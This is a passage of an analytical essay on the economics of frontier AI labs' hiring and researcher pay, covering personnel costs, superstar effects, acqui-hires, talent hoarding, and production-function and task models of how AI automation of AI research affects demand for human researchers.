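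Stock made up nearly three-quarters of the increase in personnel costs, so calling this "wages" is misleading. Companies record stock awards at an estimated value, so personnel costs can rise with the value of the shares as well as with the number of employees. The average covers all staff, so it cannot show whether researchers' pay rose faster than other employees'.

Third-quarter costs are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in three months, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The third-quarter total included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Those charges reflect employees' generosity and the value of their shares, so they don't measure the demand for researchers.

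### How many of the new employees do research?

The argument's third premise includes the claim that labs are hiring more researchers, and testing it takes some breakdown of their staff by job.

Much of the growth has an obvious commercial cause. Rijo reports that by the end of September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each paid it at least $100,000 over the previous year. That is over two such customers for every employee, and businesses that spend that much usually expect support from staff. OpenAI was recruiting specialists in what it called "technical ambassadorship", who help business customers use its products.

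The Financial Times listed product development, engineering, research and sales as the main areas for OpenAI's new staff, but Tetley's summary of its report gives no numbers for each. OpenAI's prominent hires have been similarly mixed. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists a leading AI researcher from Meta's superintelligence unit, the creator of a popular AI agent, the chief marketing officer of the software company ServiceNow, and the head of Google Cloud's partner programmes.

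Unify's breakdown of OpenAI's staff doesn't show how many researchers the company employs. It puts 56% of the staff in engineering, 4% in sales and support and 2% in legal, but has no category for research or policy. Researchers must be either missing or counted under engineering, along with the people who build the ChatGPT app. The percentages may also be badly wrong, because the departments add up to just over half of the 4,500 employees that the Financial Times reported.

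Job advertisements at least separate research from other work. Denain and Hutcheson counted 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI as research jobs, which suggests that most recruiting was for other work. Their warning about reading too much into single listings seems to apply especially to OpenAI's research jobs. *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from the job-board tracker FirstIn, listed 749 open roles at OpenAI in August 2026. One of them, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years. OpenAI probably keeps such listings up permanently and hires whenever a good candidate applies.

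Ingham reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, up from £60.7 million in 2024, according to its accounts. Share awards made up £168 million of the 2025 total. The subsidiary put its research and development costs at £117.8 million, up from £48.2 million.

If that money had all gone to staff at the average cost of £2.3 million each, it would have paid for about 50 of the 110 people. The actual number of researchers is probably lower, because research budgets usually cover more than pay and good researchers tend to cost more than the average employee. Research spending grew to about 2.4 times its previous level in a year, while administrative expenses, driven partly by staff costs, grew to about 4 times theirs.

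Even so, a research share approaching half is far above the 7% in OpenAI's job listings. London may be unusual, since it is a small office and OpenAI announced that it would build research and engineering teams there as well as a sales force. But the gap probably has more to do with definitions. "Research and development" in company accounts can include a good deal of software engineering, which Denain and Hutcheson would have put in another category. The two are hard to separate at a frontier lab, because research depends on the engineers who keep thousands of chips running during an experiment.

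A rough calculation for Anthropic shows how much the definition of research staff matters. If half of its 940 employees at the end of 2024 worked on research, it had 470 research staff. By September 2026, the company had added about 4,360 people. If 12% of them went into research, as the job listings suggest, research staff grew by about 520 and roughly doubled. If 45% did, which is the ratio of research costs to administrative expenses at OpenAI's British subsidiary, research staff grew by about 1,960, to about five times the original number.

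Both shares are crude guesses, and the second comes from a different company. But Anthropic's research staff could have stayed the same size only if almost none of the 4,360 additional people were researchers, which is very hard to believe of a company that was advertising research jobs and had just recruited a Nobel laureate. So the third premise probably holds for Anthropic, though its research staff may have grown much more slowly than the company as a whole. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker because it comes from a reported plan, a small British subsidiary and unreliable outside estimates.

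## Do record packages measure how much more a top researcher gets done?

A researcher on $100 million a year earns about 100 times as much as an ordinary researcher at a frontier lab, but she probably doesn't get 100 times as much done. Small differences in ability can produce enormous differences in pay. Labs also bid for things other than her work, such as what she knows about a rival's experiments.

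### Rosen's superstars

In 1981 Sherwin Rosen, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to explain why the best performers earn so much more than the second best when most of the audience can barely tell them apart. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement 2002) describes two conditions that his explanation needs. One person must be able to serve a vast market, as singers could once the phonograph existed. Lesser talent must also be a poor substitute for greater talent in any quantity, so that ten mediocre concerts don't add up to a great one.

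Suppose people would pay 10 cents more to hear the best singer than the second best. In a hall with 1,000 seats, the best singer is worth an extra $100. If she sells ten million recordings, she is worth an extra $1 million, though she sings no better than before.

An AI model is information that companies can copy cheaply. Clement also describes later work by the economists Boldrin and Levine, who found that superstars can emerge in markets for such products even under perfect competition, so superstar pay does not require a monopoly.

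Gabaix and Landier's *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* applies similar reasoning to chief executives. In their model, a company worth *S* gains *S* × *C* × *T* from an executive with talent *T*, where *C* is a constant, so the same extra talent is worth more at a bigger company. They fitted the model to data on large American companies and found that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, even though the most talented earns over 500% more. At a company worth $1 trillion, 0.016% is $160 million.

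That tiny percentage is estimated from the model rather than observed directly. The model assumes companies compete for executives and pay them what they are worth. Other economists think executives partly set their own pay, in which case the real differences in talent could be even smaller.

### Epoch AI's ten experiments

Epoch AI argues that AI researchers meet both of Rosen's conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, who share a handful of underlying models, so one researcher's improvement can reach every user. A lab also can't easily replace a better researcher with several weaker ones, because it has enough computing power for only so many experiments.

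Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more of the very good ones doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights.

Epoch AI doesn't put prices on the insights, but doing so shows how large the pay gap could be. Suppose each insight is worth $99 million to the lab, and very good researchers are easy to find at $1 million a year. Hiring the superstar instead of one of them saves the lab $1 million and produces one more insight, worth $99 million. The lab would therefore pay the superstar up to $100 million, which is 100 times the other researcher's pay for 1.5 times the insights. The very good researcher's two insights are worth $198 million, but she can't charge close to that because the lab could get the same two from someone else.

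The example depends heavily on the very good researchers all finding the same things. If two of them found different things, the lab could get four insights for $2 million and wouldn't need the superstar. Real researchers have different specialities and can divide up the work, so their findings surely don't overlap completely.

Meta's recruiting suggests that top researchers don't all find the same insights. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told The Information that Meta would do whatever it took to get the "50 or 70 or whatever it is" top researchers it needed, as quoted by Siegler in *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*. Zuckerberg evidently expected them to contribute different things, because if they all found the same three insights, a second researcher would be worth almost nothing to Meta, let alone a fiftieth.

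The real gap in output could also be large. Epoch AI notes that research may require several skills whose effects multiply, such as inventing algorithms and coordinating many chips. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of four such skills would get about five times as much done. Pay alone can't distinguish a gap like this from the superstar effect, and Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researchers' quality. Existing tests mostly use small, isolated tasks, whereas lab projects involve millions of lines of code and a lot of coordination.

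How much more a top researcher gets done matters for forecasts of how much automation would speed up research. If a researcher paid 100 times as much as an average colleague also produced 100 times as much, AI that matched her could speed up research far more than AI that matched the colleague. The difference would be much smaller if most of the pay gap comes from the superstar effect.

### What else the money buys

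Researchers who have trained a frontier model know which experiments failed. Chinese researchers call this kind of knowledge the "recipe", according to Wallstreetcn. The recipe includes the size of the model, the mix of data, the training method and many small tricks. One full experiment on a large model can cost from tens of millions of yuan to more than 100 million (about $14 million), so a lab can save a lot of money by hiring someone who has already seen the results. One recruiter estimated that only about 200 people in China could lead a large training run.

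In late 2024, for example, ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had worked at Alibaba on models that handle images and video as well as text. He reportedly earned more than 10 million yuan a year, and ByteDance soon made a breakthrough in the same area. We can't tell from his pay whether he brought Alibaba's methods with him or is simply very good at this work.

Labs can often get this knowledge without breaking the law. In June 2026 a US federal judge dismissed, for the second time, a lawsuit in which xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging former xAI employees to steal confidential information. The judge held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The ruling leaves companies a good deal of room to learn from the people they hire, though it doesn't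 let them take source code.

Secrets are a poor explanation for high pay over many years, though. Once a researcher has shared them, her employer doesn't need to pay for them again, and many will be out of date within a year or two.

Hiring a researcher can also hurt the company she leaves. An employee of one large Chinese company told the news site 36Kr (in an article carried by Wallstreetcn) that the company had identified a competitor's ten most important people and was approaching all of them. It encouraged those who wouldn't join to found start-ups and offered to help them find investors. The company gets no research from someone who leaves to found a start-up, so at least part of its aim was to weaken the competitor.

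ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas so that if a rival hires away one, the other can take over. A count of its researchers would therefore overstate how many it needs for the research itself.

Some star researchers are worth more to a lab than their own research because they also manage or attract other researchers. After Tencent put well-known researchers from Silicon Valley in charge of teams, recruiters began telling candidates that they could run something in China instead of being one of several hundred top researchers at OpenAI. Researchers also tend to follow one another. Axios (2025) reported that Meta had signed four OpenAI researchers on one Friday, days after reports that it had hired four others. If hiring one star persuades five colleagues to accept $10 million less each, she saves the company $50 million in addition to whatever her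 own research is worth.

Managing people seems to explain less of the size of Meta's offers. Zuckerberg said recruits wanted the fewest people reporting to them and the most chips. He also wanted the smallest group that could "fit the whole thing in their head".

Sanders and Schneier think this faith in a few brilliant people is misplaced. They cite a study of scientific papers from 1900 to 2011 that found larger collaborations consistently had more impact. But a large team may still depend on one member's choice of what to work on, so the study doesn't show how much a lab gains by hiring that person. It is better evidence that a top researcher doesn't deserve all the credit for her team's work.

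### Meta was behind and in a hurry

Meta had particular reasons to pay more than other labs in 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence Leadership Compute Talent and Data*, it had lost its lead in models with downloadable weights to the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and Zuckerberg had identified talent and computing power as Meta's two main shortcomings. SemiAnalysis put the typical offer for the new team at $200 million over four years.

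Zuckerberg argued that such offers were small next to the hundreds of billions of dollars Meta would spend on computing. At $200 million each, 70 researchers would cost $14 billion, or 7% of a $200 billion investment. That small share alone doesn't show that they are worth hiring, but they would pay for themselves if they made the computing power 10% more useful.

Delay was also expensive, because $100 billion of equipment loses about $1.7 billion of its value every month if it lasts five years. A team that put the equipment to good use a month sooner would be worth more than eight of the packages SemiAnalysis described. An established lab with a strong team would gain much less from the same people. Meta's offers therefore partly reflect how badly it needed researchers, and may exceed what those researchers would be worth elsewhere.

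One company's urgency can also raise pay at the others. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if a small fraction of companies decide to overpay, the pay of every chief executive can rise by a large amount, which they call contagion. Meta's recruiting campaign pushed OpenAI to overhaul its pay, though OpenAI's research chief told staff there were limits to what it would do to keep people, according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. OpenAI's higher pay therefore shows that it would rather pay researchers more than lose them, but not that it independently judged them to have become more productive.

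### Buying start-ups for their people

Large companies have also spent billions on start-ups mainly to get their staff. In a "reverse acqui-hire", the buyer hires the founders and key employees and pays the start-up for a licence or a stake, without buying the whole company. US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) regard these deals as mergers in disguise and asked the competition authorities to scrutinise them.

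| Buyer and start-up | Date | Reported price | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Access to its models and most of its staff |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | More than $14 billion | A 49% stake and its chief executive, Alexandr Wang |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | A licence, two founders and research staff |
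| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | A licence for its chip technology, its founder and other staff |

Hardly any of these prices can be treated as payment only for the people who moved. Nvidia presumably also placed a high value on Groq's chip technology, and Meta also got almost half of Scale AI.

The Inflection deal is the easiest to interpret. Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, and hired the founders and 70 employees, according to the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Even if the licence was worthless, Microsoft paid only about $9 million per person on top of their salaries. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, so the sum is weak evidence of what the employees could get for themselves.

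Microsoft may also have paid for a team that already worked well together. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the deal in 2024. Its *Summary of phase 1 decision* sets out guidance under which a group of employees and their know-how can count as a business if they allow the business's activities to continue. If a team is worth more together than apart, adding up its members' individual output would understate what a buyer should pay.

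Meta invested over $14 billion in Scale AI, which prepared training data for several labs. Google, Scale AI's largest customer, then cut ties with it because it now saw Scale AI as part of a competitor. Within weeks Scale AI cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors, Warren and colleagues report. Meta may have cared more about Wang and his colleagues than about the business its deal damaged, or it may not have foreseen how customers would react.

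### How a race raises the bids

A company may buy a start-up even when the purchase lowers their combined profits. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) models two rival companies and a start-up in an unrelated market. One company discovers the start-up first. If it doesn't buy, its rival gets a chance to, and the staff might suit the rival much better.

For example, suppose two rival companies could each buy a start-up that makes $10 million and will sell for that amount. The staff don't suit the first company well, so buying the start-up would raise its profit by only $5 million, and it would lose $5 million on the deal. But there is an even chance that the staff suit the rival very well. If they do, the rival would buy the start-up and the first company's profit would fall by $20 million, so doing nothing would lose the first company $10 million on average. It is therefore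 better off buying the start-up, even though the staff would be less productive after the purchase.

Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding and say that it could in principle also apply to direct recruitment. In their model, hoarding is most likely when there are few competitors and one company finds the talent before the others, and less likely when companies bid at the same time. The model fits Meta's campaign only loosely, because everyone in the field knew whom Meta was recruiting and OpenAI could make counter-offers. A company bidding for a researcher would still consider what it would lose if a rival hired her.

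In a race where the winner takes most of the profits, a lab's loss when a rival hires a top researcher can be large. Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth $1 trillion, and a researcher would raise her employer's chance of winning by one in ten thousand. Her contribution is worth $100 million. But if the rival hires her, the first lab's chance falls by the same amount, so each lab would be willing to bid up to $200 million for her. With five equally matched labs, the loss from a rival's hire is spread across the other four, and each lab would bid at most $125 million.

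Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency trading, in which firms spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society. It also says labs may misjudge how much a researcher's quality matters.

### Would a lab still bid if AI had equal judgement?

All of this makes high pay weaker evidence that a researcher is highly productive, and weaker evidence that AI couldn't do her job for much less. If *c* is again the cost of having AI do her whole job, and *r* is the value of everything else that comes with hiring her, a lab would pay her up to *c* + *r*. If *r* is $28 million, a lab might pay her $30 million even if AI could do her job for $2 million.

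But most of *r* would disappear if labs had such AI. Hiring a researcher away from OpenAI would do OpenAI little harm if it could replace her for $2 million. A star who attracts other researchers would be less useful to a lab that no longer needed them. And a company that had fallen behind could catch up faster by running more copies of the AI than by spending months on recruitment.

If AI matched the best researchers' judgement, only their knowledge of a rival's secrets would clearly keep its value, because AI would still need expensive computing power to repeat the rival's experiments. But secrets go out of date quickly, so they can't easily explain packages that depend on years of service and performance. A lab with much better AI than its rivals might also hire people just to weaken them, but that wouldn't explain why several labs bid at once. The packages are therefore still decent evidence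 that AI did not match the judgement of the very best researchers when labs made the offers.

The packages are much worse evidence of how far behind AI was. In the lab with ten experiments, the superstar is still worth about $100 million if AI can find one insight. If AI can find two, as many as a very good researcher, she is worth almost as much, because only she can find the third. Her pay would collapse only once AI could find the third as well.

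By then, AI might have replaced every very good researcher at the lab without lowering the superstar's pay. So record packages for 50 or 70 people can't show whether labs still need their ordinary researchers.

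## Can AI do more of the research while researchers become more valuable?

By late 2026 AI was doing a large part of ordinary researchers' work, and the labs were still hiring. These two facts are compatible unless AI and researchers compete for a fixed amount of work. When a machine takes over part of a job, the person who does the rest can become more valuable, and economists have worked out fairly exactly when that happens.

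### How much research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides the most direct figure, an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, which is a good reason to be cautious about the exact number. Claude also collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research but did none of it fully autonomously, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time, or nearly six for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, a count that includes staff outside research, such as salespeople.

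Anthropic reported in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff grew from roughly 2,000 to 5,300 in a year.

AI could do a large share of the work without speeding up research much, for example if it mostly did things that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its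 models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other labs' models lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

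If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' effective labour by much more, since progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would have to improve algorithms two to three times as fast to double total progress, because part of it comes from bigger training runs. Improving algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the increase, or four to nine times. Cotra raises her guess to about tenfold because researchers who work faster also run out of easy discoveries sooner. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower guess of fivefold.

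Cotra reports that Anthropic staff informally put their own gain from AI at about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of this. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, recalls an earlier METR study in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do, but the twelvefold estimate is still best read as a rough sign that the gain is large.

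Perhaps AI does the routine work while people supply the judgement. In an April 2026 document on its Mythos Preview model, quoted by Kwa, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was mainly in engineering rather than research judgement. The evidence on AI's judgement is mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Si and colleagues (2025) found AI's ideas for AI research were rated highly relative to people's ideas, whereas Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses in both taste and execution. Anthropic has released newer models since April, so people's advantage in judgement may have shrunk.

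### People and AI as two inputs

Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula for how much a firm produces from given amounts of its inputs. Let *H* be researchers' time, *M* the amount of AI labour, and *Y* the research that they produce together. In the constant-elasticity version,

*Y* = [*a* · *H*^ρ + (1 − *a*) · *M*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much people matter relative to AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily a lab switches between them. If researchers' time becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI labour, the lab uses about σ% more AI labour per researcher. Economists call the two substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

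AI can be a substitute in this sense without replacing anyone. With equal weights, σ = 2, one unit of human time and ten units of AI labour, a lab that lost all its researchers would lose 42% of its output, so it would pay a good deal to keep them.

Suppose the weights are equal, human time stays at 1, and AI labour grows from 1 to 10. The marginal product of human time is *a* · (*Y*/*H*)^(1/σ), which starts at 0.5. If σ is 0.5, output rises from 1 to only 1.82, because the shortage of human time limits the gain from more AI labour. The marginal product rises to 1.65, or 3.3 times its starting value. If σ is 2, output rises to 4.33 and the marginal product rises to 1.04, or 2.1 times where it started.

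The labour share is the part of the output's value that goes to people, calculated as their marginal product times *H*, divided by *Y*. It rises from 50% to 91% if σ is 0.5 and falls from 50% to 24% if σ is 2.

| AI labour (*M*) | σ | Research output | Marginal product of human time, relative to the start | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.82 | 3.3 | 91% |
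| 10 | 2 | 4.33 | 2.1 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 3.9 | 99% |
| 100 | 2 | 30.25 | 5.5 | 9% |

If labs pay researchers their marginal product, and a unit of research keeps its value, pay rises in every case. With 100 units of AI labour, researchers gain more when AI is a substitute than when it is a complement. In this formula, more AI labour never lowers the marginal product of human time, whatever the value of σ. So we can't tell from a rise in researchers' pay whether people and AI are complements or substitutes, and we can't conclude that AI is doing little of the work.

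### What is σ in AI research?

How a lab divides its research spending would be much more informative than pay. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab buys the cheapest mix of inputs for the research it wants, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research increases when the lab has 1% more of that input. So if people account for 30% of spending, having 10% more people would increase research by about 3%. If a lab misjudges its inputs, its spending still reflects what it believes about them.

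Labs publish almost nothing about what they spend on running AI for their own research. OpenAI did say in July 2026, in a statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Its spending on researchers cannot have grown nearly that fast. If AI labour became cheaper over those months while taking a larger share of spending, σ is above 1 in the formula. But the share presumably started very low, and the newer models could probably do work that the older ones couldn't do at all. The formula can't account for that, because its weights stay fixed.

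Kwa used the amount of code instead. Contributors at Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI sped up only that half. He then used coding and the rest of the job as the two inputs in the same formula, so his σ is the elasticity between two kinds of work. But since AI now writes most of the code and people do much of the rest, his σ is at least a hint of the elasticity between people and AI.

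The eightfold rise in code output rules out σ = 0, where extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work, because researchers would then have had no reason to more than double their output of code. At σ = 0.3, the rise would mean that AI had made coding about 114 times as fast and that researchers now spent only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and thinks σ is at least 0.5. For any σ between 0.5 and 2, he gets nearly the same gain in a researcher's total output, about 2.8-fold. He lowers his central guess to 2.5-fold because not all the new code is as useful as the old.

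Anthropic has since reported that code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times its 2024 level. Putting 45 into Kwa's formula gives strange results whether σ is low or high. At σ = 0.5, coding would have become about 550 times as fast and take up 4% of a researcher's time. At σ = 2, it would have become about 23 times as fast but take up 96%. Either σ is somewhere near 1, or much of the new code is worth very little.

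The second explanation is probably partly true. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and people ask it for programs they would never have written by hand. Kwa mentions that someone at METR had AI redo a project's whole statistical method for a single check. Writing code this way can also be fun, so people may do more of it than the research needs.

### When cheaper AI makes a lab want more researchers

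A higher marginal product does not guarantee more jobs. If each researcher gets ten times as much done, a lab could do ten times as much research with the same staff, or the same research with a tenth of the staff. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, and sees itself on that path. At the lower ratio, its 5,300 employees would do the work of 530,000, and Anthropic would keep them all only if it had that much work worth doing.

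Economists have a rule for this, usually named after John Hicks and Alfred Marshall. Write *s* for AI's share of the cost of research, and η for the elasticity of demand for research, meaning the percentage by which a lab increases its research when the cost falls by 1%. If AI labour becomes 1% cheaper and researchers' pay stays the same, the number of researchers the lab wants changes by about

*s* × (η − σ) per cent.

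The formula combines two opposing effects. The lab uses more AI and fewer people for each piece of research, which lowers the number of researchers by *s* × σ per cent. But research as a whole becomes *s* per cent cheaper, so the lab does *s* × η per cent more of it and needs more people. Cheaper AI therefore raises demand for researchers when η is greater than σ.

For example, suppose AI accounts for half the cost of research and becomes 10% cheaper. If σ is 2 and η is 3, the lab wants about 5% more researchers, even though AI is a substitute for them. If η is only 1, it wants about 5% fewer. A lab with a fixed research budget has η equal to 1, so it would hire more people when AI gets cheaper only if σ were below 1.

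A race between labs could push η well above 1. A lab that falls six months behind may lose a large part of its business. When AI makes research cheaper for every lab, one that does only as much as before falls behind those that do more. Each lab therefore has a reason to spend everything it saves on more research, and to raise more money for it. If research becomes half as expensive and η is 3, a lab does eight times as much research and its research budget quadruples.

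Labs have recently been able to afford increases of that size. Anthropic's spending on staff was nearly six times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, and its spending on computing rose almost as fast. But its revenue also multiplied, and investors were eager to fund labs, so one can't tell how much of the extra spending was a response to cheaper research. Cunningham and colleagues note that labs' budgets still depend mostly on what investors expect. If investors lost interest, η could fall close to 1 however intense the race was.

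Demand for research also has limits that more money can't remove. Ideas get harder to find, so doubling the effort may yield much less than double the progress. A lab short of chips for experiments may have little use for more labour, whether human or AI.

### When AI takes over whole tasks

When σ is below 1, the constant-elasticity formula implies that a lab without AI labour would produce no research, yet labs did plenty of research in 2020. The formula may describe small changes from where labs are now, but it is a poor account of how they got there. Task models, which divide a job into tasks, are more realistic. In these models, AI takes over some tasks completely and people move to the others.

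Suppose a piece of research is worth $1 million to a lab and consists of ten tasks, each of which takes a researcher a tenth of a year. AI then takes over the tasks one by one at negligible cost. Before automation, a researcher finishes one piece a year, so she is worth $1 million a year to the lab. Once AI does five of the tasks, she finishes two pieces a year and is worth $2 million. With eight tasks automated she is worth $5 million, and with nine she is worth $10 million. When AI takes over the tenth, the lab will pay her no more than the negligible cost of having AI do that task.

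The researcher's value rises fastest just before her last task is automated, and then it collapses. The example assumes that the lab wants ten times as much research and that the tenth piece is worth as much as the first. If the lab wanted only the original amount, it could lay off nine out of ten researchers before the last task was automated, and those who remained would have little bargaining power.

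Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find a similar rise and fall in wages in a model of the whole economy. They rank tasks by complexity and let technology automate ever more complex ones. If there are always enough tasks that technology can't yet automate, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, wages collapse once automation reaches it. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation and leaves too many workers for the remaining tasks. A lab's capital is mostly chips, so if automation outpaces its supply of chips, researchers' pay might begin to fall before the last task is automated. The sudden drop in the ten-task example is therefore probably too sharp.

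*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which one badly done task can spoil all the others. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the quality of the result is the product of the qualities of the tasks, and a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time to do the rest well. Suppose a researcher divides her day equally between designing an experiment and coding it, and does each with quality 0.5. The result has quality 0.25. Now suppose AI codes worse than she does, with quality 0.3. If she hands over the coding and spending the whole day on design raises her design quality to 1, the result still improves to 0.3.

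AI can therefore take over a task before it does the task as well as a person, but the remaining task then becomes harder to automate. AI with a design quality of 0.5 would have matched the researcher when she divided her day between tasks. Now that she spends the whole day on design, replacing her with that AI would halve the quality of the result. This is some reason to expect the last few research tasks to take longer to automate than AI's general progress suggests, though not a very strong one, since a lab might accept somewhat worse designs if it could have a thousand of them overnight.

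Anthropic has already hit this kind of bottleneck. As Claude wrote more code, people's capacity to review it became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the slower parts take up most of the time. Good reviewers are worth more in such a company, at least until AI can do the reviewing.

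Other evidence also suggests that expertise and AI complement each other. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. The users came from many occupations, so the pattern may differ for AI researchers, who were also using newer models by the autumn.

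Epoch AI expects that as research turns into managing large numbers of AI agents, productivity and pay will rise most for people with deep intuitions about research and years of experience managing it. Junior researchers who mainly ran well-defined experiments are in a worse position, because OpenAI's automated intern does roughly that work. Average pay could hide this, since it can rise even while a lab stops wanting some kinds of researcher. At the big Chinese model companies, though, pay for promising doctoral interns was still rising quickly in September 2026.

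Cunningham and colleagues think AI may help most with research whose results a lab can check cheaply, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where checking is expensive, such as designing a new model architecture. If a model needs two processes that each cost $50 million, making the first one free halves the total, but any further savings have to come from the second. Labs then have more reason to bid for people who know how to improve the second process. A researcher who specialised in the first may find that her skill has lost most of its value, even though the lab's research as a whole is speeding up.

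### A staffed lab can still be close to automation

Even forecasters who expect very fast automation have assumed that labs would keep their people for a while. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes a fictional leading lab that has fully automated coding by March 2027. The lab keeps its human engineers because it needs their complementary skills to manage huge teams of AI programmers. By June, most of its people can no longer contribute usefully, though the best researchers still help with planning and research taste.

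In that scenario, an outsider looking at the staff list in March would have seen that the lab still employed its engineers, three months before most of them were no longer needed. The dates are the forecasters' guesses, and a scenario isn't evidence that events will go that way. But it does show that continued employment wouldn't surprise people with short timelines, so seeing it gives them little reason to change their minds.

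Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks actual progress is several months ahead of that scenario, based on METR's findings. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it by the end of that year. But it is risky to extrapolate from a rise from 1% to 26% in five months, because the tasks that AI took over first were presumably the easier ones. Gans and Goldfarb's model gives another reason to expect slower progress on the rest.

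A sceptic about present automation can accept nearly all of this. If a researcher earns more because AI does the rest of her job, she must be doing something that AI cannot yet do as well for less money. So if AI complements researchers in this way, it does not yet replace the people labs are bidding for, which is the whole of the argument in its modest form.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could automate at equal cost from research that companies have actually automated, since slow adoption or regulation may keep people in their jobs. Such delays explain why a lab might not dismiss its existing researchers as soon as a better model arrives, but they are a much less convincing explanation of why the lab would compete to hire new ones at high pay.

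But the sceptic cannot conclude from this that replacement is far off. In the ten-task example, a researcher paid $10 million loses her value once AI automates one more task, while a researcher paid $1 million loses hers only once AI automates all ten. The $10 million is a sign of danger if the last task is easy to automate, and of security if it is very hard.

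## Does scarce computing power explain the demand for researchers?

Researchers need computing power to find out whether their ideas work, and no lab has enough of it to test them all. Someone who picks better large experiments to run raises the return on the lab's spending on chips. Labs might therefore pay a great deal for research taste even while AI writes nearly all the code.

Suppose a lab has enough experiment compute (computing power for testing research ideas) to run 100 large experiments a year at $5 million each. One in ten leads to an improvement, so the lab gets ten improvements a year. Then it hires a researcher who raises the success rate from 10% to 11%, which gives it an eleventh. Without her, the lab would have needed ten more experiments, costing $50 million, to get the same result. AI that writes the code ten times as fast would help much less, because the lab would still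 have chips for only 100 experiments.

Labs can't always save computing power by running small experiments, because some techniques work only in large models. One researcher interviewed by Forethought gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. METR (2026) notes that a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it can see how well a new training method performs in a frontier model.

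### What better choices are worth

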